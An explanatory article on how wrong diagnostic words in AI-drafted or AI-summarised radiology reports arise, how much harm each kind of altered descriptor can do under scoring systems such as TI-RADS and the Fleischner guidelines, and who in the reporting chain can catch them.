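# Can clinicians catch altered diagnostic wording in AI-assisted reading?

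## Diagnostic wording, AI drafts and clinician sign-off

A radiology report is a written description of a medical scan by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images. The doctor who requested the scan usually relies on the report to treat the patient. In the last few years, some hospitals have begun using AI software to write a first version, the AI draft, which the radiologist corrects and approves. This approval, called the sign-off, makes the report final. Other AI software may then summarise the report, code it for billing or answer questions about it. A wrong word can pass through any of these stages and still read naturally, so the patient depends on someone noticing it.

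### The parts of a report

*Chatbots in Radiology*, a review of language models in medical imaging, divides a typical report into the indication (why the patient had the scan), the findings (what the radiologist observed) and the impression (what the findings add up to). Advice on what to do next, the recommendation, sits inside the impression or under a heading of its own. An invented chest CT report shows how the parts fit together:

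> Indication: Ex-smoker aged 64. Follow-up of a lung nodule.
>
> Comparison: Chest CT six months ago.
>
> Findings: Solid nodule in the right upper lobe, 9 mm, with an irregular margin. It measured 6 mm six months ago. Mild emphysema. No pleural effusion.
>
> Impression: Growing nodule in the right upper lobe, suspicious for lung cancer.
>
> Recommendation: PET-CT and referral to the lung cancer clinic.

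A nodule is a small rounded spot in the lung, emphysema is damage to the air sacs, a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and PET-CT is a further scan that helps tell cancer from harmless tissue. Most of a report's medical content is in a few short expressions. A diagnostic descriptor is a word, phrase or number that states a finding's side, size, shape, severity, certainty, presence or change over time. It becomes an altered descriptor when it no longer matches what the image or the original report supports.

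| What the descriptor states | In the sample report | An altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Side | right upper lobe | left upper lobe |
| Size | 9 mm | 4 mm |
| Shape | irregular margin | smooth margin |
| Severity | mild emphysema | severe emphysema |
| Certainty | suspicious for lung cancer | unlikely to be lung cancer |
| Presence | no pleural effusion | pleural effusion |
| Change over time | growing | stable |

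Some of these changes would alter the course of the patient's treatment and others would barely affect it, but each produces a phrase that a radiologist might well have written.

### From image to signed text

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. A vision-language model also takes in images. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical AI in Radiology* that one common design uses an encoder to turn the image into numbers, then converts these into the same form as the numbers that represent words. The language model can then generate text from both the image and the words.

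The best-described example in live care comes from Northwestern Medicine, a group of twelve hospitals around Chicago that built its own system to draft reports on plain radiographs (ordinary X-rays). Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed its use between November 2023 and April 2024. When an examination ends, a server collects the new images, one earlier study for comparison and a few lines of clinical data: the procedure, the reason for it, the time since the earlier study and the reading radiologist's name. The model drafts a report from these in a median of three seconds. The radiologist opens the draft as a template in the usual dictation software, checks it, edits it and signs.

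Other systems work only from text, either writing the impression from findings a radiologist has dictated or rearranging an existing report under standard headings. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies and kept these tasks separate because their risks differ. If the findings say "left upper lobe" by mistake, a model that works from them will most likely repeat "left" in the impression, so the two sections will match even though both contradict the scan. Such models can also introduce their own errors. *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* warns of output that reads well but contains unsupported statements, and *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* lists the handling of left and right among the known weaknesses of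 general-purpose models.

Sign-off also varies. The Northwestern study of reporting times covered only cases that a radiologist handled without a trainee. In the trial behind *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists modified the AI draft and a senior radiologist then revised and finalised it, so two readers had a chance to catch a wrong word.

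Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues measured how much radiologists changed the drafts using the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, inserted and deleted between draft and final report, divided by the length of the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest radiographs and 0.63 for other body parts. Edits this heavy show that radiologists did not simply accept the drafts, but they don't show that the edits fixed the words that needed correcting. In the sample report, the findings, impression and recommendation total 44 words, so correcting one "left" back to "right" would give a word error rate of about 0.02, far less than a change of house style would produce.

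In the same study, radiologists spent a mean of 160 seconds per examination with the draft and 189 without it, a saving of 15.5%. Colleagues who rated 800 reports, without knowing which had started as drafts, found no difference in clinical accuracy. There were 17 corrections after signing among 11,980 reports with a draft and 16 among 11,980 without. The accuracy and correction figures are evidence against a large drop in quality, but they too could miss a small number of altered descriptors. A department issues a correction only after somebody notices the error, and 400 peer-reviewed reports with a draft are a small sample for catching a fault that might occur once in several hundred.

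### Software that reads the reports

Hartsock and colleagues describe three main uses for software that processes reports: sorting free text into a fixed structure, extracting items such as findings and markers of uncertainty or time, and answering questions such as whether a cancer has progressed. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) adds billing codes and a program that checks for overdue follow-up examinations. A report processed by any of these tools is an AI-consumed report, and the tool's output depends on the report's descriptors. If the report says "stable nodule", for example, a follow-up tracker may not flag the PET-CT as overdue.

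Northwestern ran a program of this kind on the drafts themselves, screening their wording for an unexpected pneumothorax (air that has escaped around the lung) serious enough to need a call to the treating team. The program ran silently, so no clinician received an alert. It missed nine of the 33 cases that met the study's definition. In eight of the nine, the radiologist qualified the pneumothorax in the final report with words such as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain", while the draft reported no significant pneumothorax.

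### How many departments use drafting

The firmest national figures come from the UK, where 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025 and 58% used it to pick out features on scans, but only 11% used it to draft reports (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*). Of the departments that used it for drafting, 24% found that it cut their workload, the highest share for any use of AI in radiology. Every clinical director of radiology answered the annual census behind these figures, so a skewed sample cannot explain them. But the percentages are of departments, so one where a single radiologist tries out drafting counts the same as one that uses AI to draft every report. Departments have a reason to use AI drafting more widely, since reporting takes up 48% of a consultant radiologist's time, according to the College's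 *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*.

In 2026, makers of drafting software received "breakthrough device" designations from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. A designation is meant to speed a product towards patients but is not permission to sell it. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, reported one in March for Cognita Chest X-Ray, apparently the first for a generative model in radiology. Aidoc (2026) announced another in June for First Read, and named errors and automation bias as known risks of such products. Harrison.ai followed in November. Its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes its drafting device as investigational and uncleared, and adds that only 16% of breakthrough devices have reached marketing authorisation.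 It also claims that reporting time fell by 49% in a pilot study, about three times the saving that Northwestern measured in daily work. This figure is best treated as a company's early result.

In June 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved M4CXR, as Kim (2026) reported for the news service Edaily. The program writes preliminary chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of normal and abnormal findings.

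The available figures for AI-consumed reports are much rougher. In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, 72% of US physicians used AI for at least one purpose in their practice in 2026. In *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, 249 of 1,005 British family doctors used generative AI at work, 87 of them for documentation after appointments. Both surveys cover many kinds of AI, so they show how many doctors have access to such tools, not how many radiology reports the tools process.

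### What each reviewer can compare a word with

At sign-off, the radiologist has the scan and can compare "irregular" in the sample report with the nodule's edge, "9 mm" with a new measurement and "growing" with the scan from six months ago. Every descriptor in the table can be checked this way, although a hedge such as "suspicious for" expresses a judgement and has no single correct value on the image. The radiologist may not make every comparison in the two or three minutes that a report takes.

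The referring clinician usually works from the text of the report. They can check the impression against the findings, and the whole report against earlier reports and the patient. Examining the chest may reveal that an effusion is on the side opposite the one reported, but no bedside examination can show whether a 9 mm nodule has a smooth edge.

Even the comparisons within the text depend on how much of it the clinician reads. *Case-matched retrieval* calls the impression "often the only part a referring clinician reads closely". Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, asked 1,253 French physicians about CT and MRI reports. But only 17.4% read just the conclusion (the French counterpart of the impression), while 28.5% read everything. Another 9.9% skipped the report and looked at the images, and 31.8% decided whether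 to read the findings after seeing the conclusion. An impression altered to "stable nodule" gives this last group less reason to look at the findings, where "9 mm" and "6 mm six months ago" would show that the nodule had grown.

Wrong wording can also carry over into physicians' notes and decisions. In the survey, 55.7% of physicians said they copied the radiologist's conclusion word for word into their own notes, and 86% said they often or always followed a recommendation for more imaging. About 7% admitted to a medical error caused by careless reading of a report. These percentages are rough because the response rate was 7.4% and most respondents were under 35. Respondents also probably overstated how carefully they read reports.

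The wording errors an AI tool can catch depend on its input, so anyone evaluating one should check what it receives before assessing how capable it is. A summariser that receives only the report can detect a contradiction within the text, such as a "growing" nodule that measured 6 mm before and measures 4 mm now. It can't detect that "right" has become "left" if the change appears in both the findings and the impression, because the two still agree. With last year's report, the same tool could catch the change of side, and a tool with the scan could in principle check the word against the image, as a radiologist does.

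### What counts as an altered descriptor

A signed report might describe a nodule's edge as "smooth" when it is irregular. If the radiologist looked at the edge and judged it smooth, the image was misread and the wording accurately records that mistaken judgement. If the radiologist judged it irregular but "smooth" got into the text through a dictation slip or an uncorrected draft, the word is an altered descriptor. Asking the radiologist would usually show which happened, because a radiologist who had misread the image would defend "smooth", while one who had read it correctly would be surprised to see the word. Nobody can usefully ask a vision-language model the same question, so "smooth" in its draft counts as an altered descriptor whenever the image doesn't support it.

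An omission leaves out a finding, as when the sentence about a nodule is missing. Huang, Zhu and Ni define omission errors as missed findings that matter clinically, and commission errors as unsupported findings that the software added. Errors in descriptors of presence can fit both categories. If a patient has an effusion and the draft reads "no pleural effusion", a study may count an omission, even though the reader sees a false statement rather than a gap. Figures for omissions and altered descriptors can therefore overlap, so adding them together would count some errors twice.

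A harmless synonym, such as "enlarging" for "growing" or "0.9 cm" for "9 mm", changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Radiologists routinely make such changes to suit their own style, and a reviewer who flags one raises a false alarm.

None of these distinctions depends on motive. A person with access to the reporting system could deliberately change "right" to "left", and the result would be identical to a dictation slip. Consistency is a weak clue to intent. A slip often changes one mention and leaves the other intact, while someone trying to deceive can change both. But a model that writes the impression from faulty findings also produces a consistent error, without anyone intending it. Stored versions are more helpful. Northwestern's system logged each draft and final report, and comparing the two would show whether the word changed between them, though not why. The referring clinician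 normally has only the final text and must deal with the wrong word without knowing where it came from.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and automation bias

The catch rate is the share of altered descriptors that a reader or a program flags or corrects. If 20 reports each contain one altered descriptor and a radiologist corrects 13 of them, the catch rate is 65%.

The false alarm rate is the share of correct reports that a reader or a program flags. If a program flags 6 of 200 correct reports, its false alarm rate is 3%.

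Neither number means much alone, since a program that flags every report catches every error. When errors are rare, even a false alarm rate below 0.1% can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Northwestern's pneumothorax screening shows this, although it looked for a disease rather than a wrong word. The program found 24 of the 33 qualifying cases among 97,651 radiographs, a sensitivity of 72.7%, and correctly left 99.9% of the rest unflagged. But 54 of its 78 flags were on radiographs that did not meet the definition.

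Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might sign a draft that reads "smooth margin" when the available scan shows a ragged edge. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines automation bias more broadly as over-reliance on automation and associates it with time pressure and heavy workload. The difference matters when a hospital investigates a missed error, because the narrower definition excludes a family doctor who acted on "smooth margin" with only the text and no evidence against it.

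## Ranking descriptors by the harm a changed word can do

A radiologist with two or three minutes for a report can't check every descriptor equally carefully, so a department has to decide which words to check most closely. If "mild emphysema" becomes "severe emphysema", the patient may have an unnecessary breathing test. If "left kidney" becomes "right kidney", a surgeon may plan to remove the wrong one. With a table that ranks descriptors by harm, reviewers can see which words to check first, and anyone testing the review can see which errors it must catch.

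### Building the ranked table

Ranking is easiest to start with one type of examination, because a word that decides the treatment in a thyroid ultrasound may hardly matter in a chest X-ray. Each descriptor that appears regularly needs a real phrase and its most believable wrong version, meaning one that a radiologist could have written about a different patient. The next step is to work out what the referring clinician would do after reading each version. Where a published rule links the wording to a decision, this is simple arithmetic. Elsewhere it means asking the surgeons, oncologists and emergency doctors who act on the reports, since a radiologist may not know whether a particular surgeon looks at the scan before operating.

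The descriptors below are ranked by how bad the worst likely outcome of a changed word is and how soon it could happen. There is less time to notice a mistake before a drug given within the hour than before an operation next month. The ranking is a judgement for a general hospital, and a breast clinic would probably put shape and margin much higher.

| Rank | Descriptor | Original phrase | Altered phrase | Likely change in care | What could expose it |
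|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negation | "Acute haemorrhage" on a head CT | "No acute haemorrhage" | Doctors treating a suspected stroke may give a clot-dissolving drug, which can make the bleeding fatal | The report, if another sentence describes the bleed; otherwise only the image |
| 2 | Side | "Solid mass in the left kidney" | "Solid mass in the right kidney" | A surgeon may plan to remove the healthy kidney | The report, if one mention is still correct; otherwise an earlier report |
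| 3 | Recommendation | "Refer to the lung cancer clinic" | "No follow-up needed" | A patient with a treatable cancer goes home without an appointment | The report, because the advice doesn't fit the impression |
| 4 | Change over time | "The liver metastases have shrunk" | "The liver metastases have grown" | An oncologist may stop a treatment that is working | Measurements in the report, or an earlier report |
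| 5 | Size and unit | "9 mm solid lung nodule" | "4 mm solid lung nodule" | An early scan or biopsy becomes an optional scan after a year, or nothing | An earlier report, or the image |
| 6 | Shape and margin | "Taller-than-wide" thyroid nodule | "Wider-than-tall" thyroid nodule | A biopsy becomes a repeat scan after a year | The report, if it gives a score or both dimensions; otherwise only the image |
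| 7 | Certainty | "Suspicious for metastasis" | "Probably benign" | A repeat scan may replace a biopsy | The rest of the report, or the radiologist who chose the words |

(Metastases are tumours that have spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body.)

The recommendation ranks high because clinicians tend to act on it directly, as the French survey suggests. It is also one of the easier descriptors to check, since "no follow-up needed" looks odd right below "suspicious for lung cancer".

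The direction of a change matters too. A falsely alarming word usually leads to another test, which may reveal the error, but a falsely reassuring word can lead a clinician to skip the test that would have revealed it. The liver example is an exception because an oncologist might change the drugs without repeating the scan. Where the two directions have different consequences, each needs its own row.

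### A thyroid nodule that loses three points

Thyroid ultrasound is a good place to practise, because a scoring system turns the radiologist's words into points and the points into a recommendation. *ACR Thyroid Imaging, Reporting and Data System (TI-RADS)* (Tessler, Middleton and colleagues, 2017) sets out the system, which is published by the American College of Radiology (ACR). The radiologist chooses one term each for a nodule's composition, brightness, shape and margin, then every term that applies to any bright specks inside it. The total score places the nodule on one of five levels, from TR1 (benign) to TR5 (highly suspicious). The level and the nodule's largest diameter determine whether the radiologist recommends a biopsy, in which a doctor draws out cells through a fine needle.

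The 2017 edition was still current when the radiology news site AuntMinnie interviewed Tessler about a new edition planned for later in 2026. A department should recalculate its examples once that edition appears. It should also confirm which system its radiologists use, because the European practice recommendations in *ESR Essentials* (2025) name both ACR TI-RADS and a separate European system, EU-TIRADS.

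A 12 mm nodule scores 7 points if it is solid (2 points), hypoechoic, meaning darker than the surrounding thyroid (2 points), and taller-than-wide (3 points), with a smooth margin and no bright specks (0 points each). That score makes it TR5, which qualifies for biopsy from 10 mm. If "taller-than-wide" becomes "wider-than-tall", the shape scores 0 and the total drops to 4. The nodule is then TR4, for which follow-up starts at 10 mm and biopsy at 15 mm. Instead of a biopsy, the patient gets ultrasound scans after one, two, three and five years.

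In a partial analysis of more than 3,000 nodules with a proven diagnosis, Tessler and colleagues' committee found a cancer risk of at least 20% at TR5 and between 5% and 20% at TR4. The altered word therefore delays a biopsy for a patient with at least a 20% risk of cancer. Shape ranks low in the general table because many thyroid cancers grow slowly, so a year's delay will often do little harm.

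The one-year scan may correct the error if the person doing it assesses the shape again. If they copy the old description and only measure the nodule, the error can last much longer. TI-RADS defines enlargement as growth of 20% and at least 2 mm in at least two dimensions, or growth in volume by half. A diameter could grow from 12 mm to 14.4 mm, meeting the 20% criterion, and still be below the 15 mm at which a TR4 nodule qualifies for biopsy.

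Other single changes to the same report have quite different effects:

| Change to the 12 mm nodule's report | Points | Level | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 | TR5 | Biopsy |
| "Taller-than-wide" to "wider-than-tall" | 4 | TR4 | Follow-up |
| "Hypoechoic" to "isoechoic" (as bright as its surroundings) | 6 | TR4 | Follow-up |
| "Solid" to "mixed cystic and solid" | 6 | TR4 | Follow-up |
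| "12 mm" to "9 mm" | 7 | TR5 | Yearly follow-up |
| "12 mm" to "21 mm" | 7 | TR5 | Biopsy |
| "Smooth" to "irregular" margin | 9 | TR5 | Biopsy |

Losing one point does as much harm here as losing three, because 7 is the lowest score for TR5. If the nodule had also contained punctate echogenic foci, tiny bright specks worth 3 points, its original score would have been 10. The wrong shape would then have lowered the score to 7, and biopsy would still have been recommended. A 16 mm nodule would also have kept its biopsy recommendation, because it exceeds the TR4 size threshold too. Whether a wrong word does harm therefore depends on the nodule's size and other features. The ranked table is good enough for deciding what reviewers should check, but anyone writing a test case needs to recalculate the result for that nodule.

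Even a recalculated result gives only the system's recommendation. Tessler and colleagues present the system as guidance and expect doctors also to weigh the patient's other illnesses, risk factors and wishes. A specialist worried about family history might order a biopsy that the system doesn't recommend.

### A lung nodule near a size threshold

For lung nodules that turn up by chance on a CT scan, many hospitals use the 2017 guidelines of the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists. They apply to adults aged 35 or over who have no known cancer and a working immune system. For a single solid nodule the recommendations are:

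| Diameter | Patient at low risk of lung cancer | Patient at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | No routine follow-up | Optional CT at 12 months |
| 6 to 8 mm | CT at 6 to 12 months, then consider another at 18 to 24 months | CT at 6 to 12 months, then another at 18 to 24 months |
| Over 8 mm | Consider CT at 3 months, PET-CT or biopsy | Consider CT at 3 months, PET-CT or biopsy |

Suppose a heavy smoker has a CT after a car accident and it shows a solid 9 mm nodule. His doctors should consider a CT at three months, a PET-CT or a biopsy. If the report is altered to read "4 mm", they could reasonably scan him again in a year or not at all. If he were a non-smoker at low risk, the altered report would give nobody a reason to look at the nodule again.

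The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "12 mm" to "20 mm" leaves the patient in the same row of the table, while changing "9 mm" to "8 mm" moves them into the "6 to 8 mm" row and can postpone the next scan by several months. The one-millimetre change is also nearly impossible to prove by remeasuring the nodule, because two careful radiologists could measure it as 8 mm and 9 mm. Test cases should therefore use larger changes that still cross a threshold, such as 9 mm to 4 mm.

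Wrong units tend to be easy to notice. A "9 cm nodule" would fill much of a lung lobe, and radiologists call anything over 3 cm a mass. A wrong digit is more dangerous because the result still looks plausible.

A changed texture word can alter care even when the reported size is correct. If "solid" becomes "ground-glass", which means a hazy patch through which the lung's vessels remain visible, the recommended follow-up for the same 9 mm finding becomes a CT at 6 to 12 months and then every two years until year five. This schedule suits a slow-growing lesion but could be too slow for a solid one.

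The thresholds don't cover every lung nodule. In the sample report in the previous section, the nodule had grown from 6 mm to 9 mm, and growth is itself a reason for concern. Scans from lung cancer screening programmes follow another ACR system, Lung-RADS. The 2026 version calls for sizes in whole millimetres and redefines growth to allow for variation between measurements, according to UA.News' *US College of Radiology updates lung CT evaluation rules*. A reviewer therefore needs to check the indication to see whether the scan was part of screening before working out the harm from a changed size.

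### Sorting alterations by what could expose them

The harm from an altered descriptor also depends on whether anyone can find it in time. Some alterations leave a contradiction within the report. If the thyroid report still reads "7 points, TR5" after the shape has changed to "wider-than-tall", anyone who adds up the terms will get 4. The nodule's dimensions can also contradict the new wording, because a nodule 9 mm wide and 12 mm high is taller than it is wide. Neither check requires the scan, so software can do both.

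Automatic scoring prevents addition errors, but the score can then no longer serve as an independent check on the wording. Tessler and colleagues designed TI-RADS with reporting templates and decision-support software in mind. A template that calculates the total from the chosen terms will print "4 points, TR4" next to the wrong shape, and the report will be consistent. Asking radiologists to record the height and width separately would restore an independent check, provided the software doesn't fill in the shape from those numbers.

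Other alterations are consistent within the report but contradict another document, such as last year's report, the referral letter or the notes from an operation. An earlier report is better evidence for some descriptors than for others. A nodule can't move from the left lung to the right, so a change of side between two reports means that one of them is wrong or that they describe different nodules. But nodules sometimes shrink, so a change from "6 mm" to "4 mm" is only a reason for a reviewer to check the scan. A first scan usually has no earlier report to compare it with, and newly discovered nodules are often the ones that need a decision.

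The remaining alterations can be detected only by checking the image. A typical example is a report without a score in which the description of a newly found thyroid nodule's margin has been changed from "irregular" to "smooth". The report is internally consistent and no other document mentions the nodule, so neither the referring clinician nor a text-only program can find the error by reading. Someone has to open the scan and look at the nodule's edge, though nothing in the report suggests that they should.

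Even a radiologist who checks the image may not be able to tell whether a descriptor is correct. Tessler and colleagues warn that an irregular margin can be difficult to recognise when the nodule is poorly defined, lies in patchy thyroid tissue or touches other nodules. Some members of the same committee had begun a separate project to measure how much readers differ in assigning such features. A second radiologist who sees a slightly ragged edge described as "smooth" might put it down to a difference of opinion, and experts can disagree in the same way about errors planted for a test. By contrast, one look at a correctly labelled scan is usually enough to check "left" or "right".

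An image-only alteration can also delay its own discovery. Probably no one will examine the nodule's edge again until the next scan, and the wrong word may have postponed that scan by a year or cancelled it.

A department can use both columns of the ranked table to decide who checks which descriptors. "No follow-up needed" below a suspicious impression is dangerous but visible in the text, so a program or a colleague without the scan can look for it. A haemorrhage missing from an otherwise consistent head CT report is just as dangerous, but a radiologist has to check the image to find it. Radiologists' limited time is best spent on the high-ranking descriptors that only they can check.

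### How often wrong words appear by accident

These errors can occur without an attacker. The largest recent count comes from Union Hospital in Wuhan, China, where Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) measured error rates in 571,264 finalised Chinese radiology reports from July 2022 to June 2023, before introducing the error-detection program described in *RadCLARE*. The wrong side appeared in 363 reports (0.06%) and the wrong unit in 117 (0.02%). Spelling mistakes were far more common, affecting 23,573 reports (4.13%).

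Even an error rate of 0.06% meant that this hospital signed off about one wrong-side report a day for a year. The risk is higher for reports that mention a side, since the 0.06% rate also covers many reports with no "left" or "right" in them.

The true rate of wrong-side errors may also be higher. Counts on this scale presumably came from the program, which reads only text and so would miss a wrong side repeated throughout a report, along with most other errors that only an image could expose. The seven error categories were spelling, side, units, sex, age, type of scan and "other". Shape, certainty, negation and change over time had no separate categories, so the study gives no rate for them.

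In the same study, two radiologists checked a sample of 1,000 reports from the same year, and a third reviewed their work. They found 35 wrong-side errors, or 3.5%, which is more than 50 times the rate in the full set. They found 506 errors of all kinds, but the overall rate of 4.19% would predict about 42 faulty reports in a sample that size. Pan and colleagues describe the sample as randomly selected, but the nearly even split between faulty and correct reports suggests that someone enriched it with errors to test the program. If the sample was random, the year-long count missed most of the errors. Until another hospital repeats the count, 0.06% is a reasonable starting estimate for wrong-side errors visible in the text, and 3.5% should not go into a risk calculation.

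The spelling figure is the study's closest measure of the dictation error rate, but it combines words that sound alike with ordinary typing mistakes. One example in *RadCLARE* translates as "left lung business". In Mandarin, "business" and "upper lobe" are both pronounced *shangye*, with different tones. A reader will notice that phrase and guess what it should be, so the mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone. Slips are dangerous when they produce another sensible medical phrase, such as "hyperechoic" (brighter than its surroundings) for "hypoechoic" in a dictated English report. Most of a department's dictation errors will be harmless, so it would learn more by counting only those that change a descriptor in the ranked table.

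The share of reports containing any error also varied by type of scan, from 1.72% for plain X-rays to 4.29% for CT and 7.57% for MRI. One explanation is that more complex scans have longer reports, which give more opportunities for mistakes. Whatever the cause, a department that tests its review process only on chest X-rays could underestimate the problem elsewhere. Human radiologists wrote these reports, and an AI draft may contain fewer misspellings and more wrong words that are correctly spelled, so the Wuhan rates can't be assumed to apply to AI drafts.

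### Where different wording does no harm

A reviewer who objects to every unfamiliar phrase will soon annoy colleagues, who may start ignoring the objections. Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025) provide useful borderline cases in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*. They compared breast imaging reports drafted by residents (doctors training in radiology) with the final versions corrected by attendings (senior radiologists). GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, summarised the differences in 5,000 pairs. Unclear or ambiguous descriptions were the most common problem, at 35%, followed by inconsistent terminology at 32%, missing findings at 28%, and unsuitable or absent follow-up recommendations at 8%.

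Four attendings and four residents then judged another 100 pairs, deciding whether the resident had missed or added an important finding, whether the resident had described a finding wrongly, and whether the resident's overall assessment fitted the description. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.767 for findings but only 0.595 for descriptions and 0.567 for assessments. The attendings alone agreed more, but still only at 0.646 for descriptions. The readers had little difficulty seeing the changes, because the screen highlighted the attending's additions in green and deletions in red, so they mostly differed over whether the changes mattered.

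In about 10% of the analysed comments on GPT-4o's verdicts, readers complained that it was too strict about style or interchangeable terms, and in another 4% they complained that it had raised a point of no clinical importance. One reader dismissed the difference between "low suspicion" and "suspicious" in a description of calcifications, and said that the relevant difference was how widely the calcifications were spread. Under BI-RADS, the ACR's scoring system for breast imaging, suspicious findings justify a biopsy whether the suspicion is low or high, so the difference in wording would probably not have affected the next step.

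Much of the variation came from habit. Some attendings listed the size and position of every cyst, while others wrote "benign cysts in both breasts". Some wrote "nodule" where BI-RADS prefers "mass", or "cluster" where it prefers "group". Verdone and colleagues consider the importance of such differences subjective when the BI-RADS category and the recommendation stay the same. Reviewers can usually let the wording stand in those cases.

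The rule still needs some care. A resident wrote that an asymmetry, a denser area in one breast, was "less conspicuous" on additional views, and the attending changed this to "effaces", meaning it disappeared. A reader called the terms interchangeable, but GPT-4o may have been right to flag the difference. Under the BI-RADS criteria that the researchers gave GPT-4o, an asymmetry that only partly effaces is "probably benign", which normally means a repeat scan within about six months, while one that disappears completely can count as normal overlapping tissue. The attending had also added that the area was compatible with benign tissue, which the resident's phrase alone did not establish.

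Another reader compared a report of a cyst with "indistinct margins" to one in which the attending called the cyst benign, and commented that "only descriptors differ." The reader meant only that both reports mentioned the same finding. The difference could still matter, because an indistinct margin can be a sign of cancer.

The study can't show how readers judge a single altered word because it excluded pairs that differed by 50 or fewer character edits, and turning "left" into "right" takes only four. The researchers also treated the attending's version as correct without rechecking the images, so some of what they counted as residents' errors may have been accurate. The evidence is best used to build a list of acceptable synonyms, which reviewers can keep beside the ranked table to avoid false alarms.

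Such a list needs regular updates. The reports date from June 2023 onwards, when the 2013 edition of BI-RADS was in force, but the ACR released a comprehensive revision in December 2025 (Radiology Business, *ACR outlines key changes in the new BI-RADS guidelines*). During the changeover, the same finding may appear under an old term in last year's report and a new one in this year's. A reviewer comparing the two needs to know which old and new terms mean the same thing before treating the difference as an altered descriptor.

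## Tracing where report text can change

A descriptor such as "irregular" may be correct when a radiologist signs a report but changed to a wrong one before a surgeon reads it. A department needs to know where descriptors can change as well as which ones are dangerous to get wrong. The table below follows a report through a hospital that uses one AI tool to draft reports and another to summarise the signed text. It lists errors that could occur at each step, based on how the step works, but doesn't show how often they occur.

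| Step | How a descriptor could change | Who could notice | What they could compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft | The model misreads the scan or repeats a mistake from the request | The radiologist | The scan and earlier scans |
| Dictation and editing | Speech recognition mishears a word, or an edit corrects one mention and misses another | The radiologist, or a checker | The scan, the draft and the rest of the report |
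| Sign-off | No word changes, but a wrong one becomes final | The radiologist, and a second reader if there is one | The scan and earlier scans |
| Transfer between systems | Software cuts off text, drops a symbol or shows an old version | The referring clinician or IT staff | The signed copy in the radiology system |
| AI summary | The model drops a hedge or swaps a side | Whoever reads the summary | The full report |
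| Treatment | A clinician misreads a word or copies it wrongly | The clinician, a colleague or the patient | The report, the patient and sometimes the scan |

### Up to the signature

An AI draft can be wrong even if the model interprets the image well, because the image isn't its only input. Northwestern's system also receives the reason for the examination. If a request reads "follow-up of left lung nodule" when the nodule is on the right, the draft may repeat "left". The radiologist can catch this by looking at the scan. Comparing the draft with the request would give false reassurance, because both contain the same error.

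Dictation and editing introduce further errors. Speech recognition may drop the "no" from "no pleural effusion", and a radiologist who corrects the side in the findings may forget to correct it in the impression. An edit can also introduce an error after the report has been checked. Suppose a radiologist compares every descriptor with the scan, then rewrites a sentence for style and types "4 mm" instead of "9 mm". The earlier comparison doesn't cover the new sentence, so the radiologist has to check the report against the scan after the last edit.

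Sign-off is the last point at which one person has the scan, the report text and the authority to change that text. Even when a senior radiologist revises a junior's report, as in the DeepSeek trial, nobody reviews the senior's edits unless the report goes back to the junior.

### After the signature

The signed report usually goes from the radiology system to the hospital's main patient record, and often to a family doctor's system. The receiving software might cut off a long report or remove a symbol, so that "<5 mm" becomes "5 mm". It might also keep showing the original text after the radiologist issues a correction.

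The radiologist is unlikely to notice the change, because they have moved on to other scans and, if they reopen the report, will see the correct copy in their own system. If a surgeon phones to ask whether the report is right, the radiologist could truthfully say yes while the surgeon is looking at different text. Reading the descriptor aloud ("You reported a mass in the right kidney?") would expose the difference.

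Transfer errors are much easier to detect than a wrong word in an AI draft, provided somebody has set up the comparison, because a correct version exists. A program can compare the received copy with the signed one word for word, without any medical knowledge. Digital signatures and change logs can serve the same purpose.

A fault in sharing reports can last for years. Green reported in *HNZ blames IT error after 180 radiology reports weren't sent* that 180 reports from New Zealand's Northland region had not reached the doctors who requested the scans. Most of the failures dated from June 2025 and some from 2023, but the health service wrote to staff about them only in April 2026. It blamed an IT error in the system for sharing reports, and its initial investigation found no significant harm.

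Those reports were missing, and Tim Malloy, a family doctor in the region, told Green that the requesting doctor would generally notice if a report never came. A family doctor who was only due a copy wouldn't know to look for it. An altered report ought to be harder to notice than a missing one, because it arrives on time and even the requesting doctor has no reason to follow up.

### How a summary loses uncertainty

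Suppose a CT report reads, "Liver lesion, probably a haemangioma, but metastasis not excluded. MRI recommended." An AI tool asked for a one-line history might write "liver haemangioma" (a harmless tangle of blood vessels). This keeps the report's diagnosis but leaves out the uncertainty and the recommendation, so a clinician who reads only that line sees no reason to order the MRI.

Hedges are easy to lose when a summary shortens its source. "Probably" and "not excluded" name no disease or body part, so the sentence still seems complete without them. But radiologists use these words to warn the reader that the question is open. A clinician who sees "probably" may open the full report, call the radiologist or order another test. "Liver haemangioma" without the hedge prompts none of these checks, so the clinician is also less likely to discover that the hedge is missing.

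A checker that only confirms that each diagnosis in the summary appears in the report would pass this example. To catch the change, it would also need to compare how certainly the two texts state each diagnosis. A clinician can make the same comparison, but only by reading the full report, which takes the time that the summary was supposed to save.

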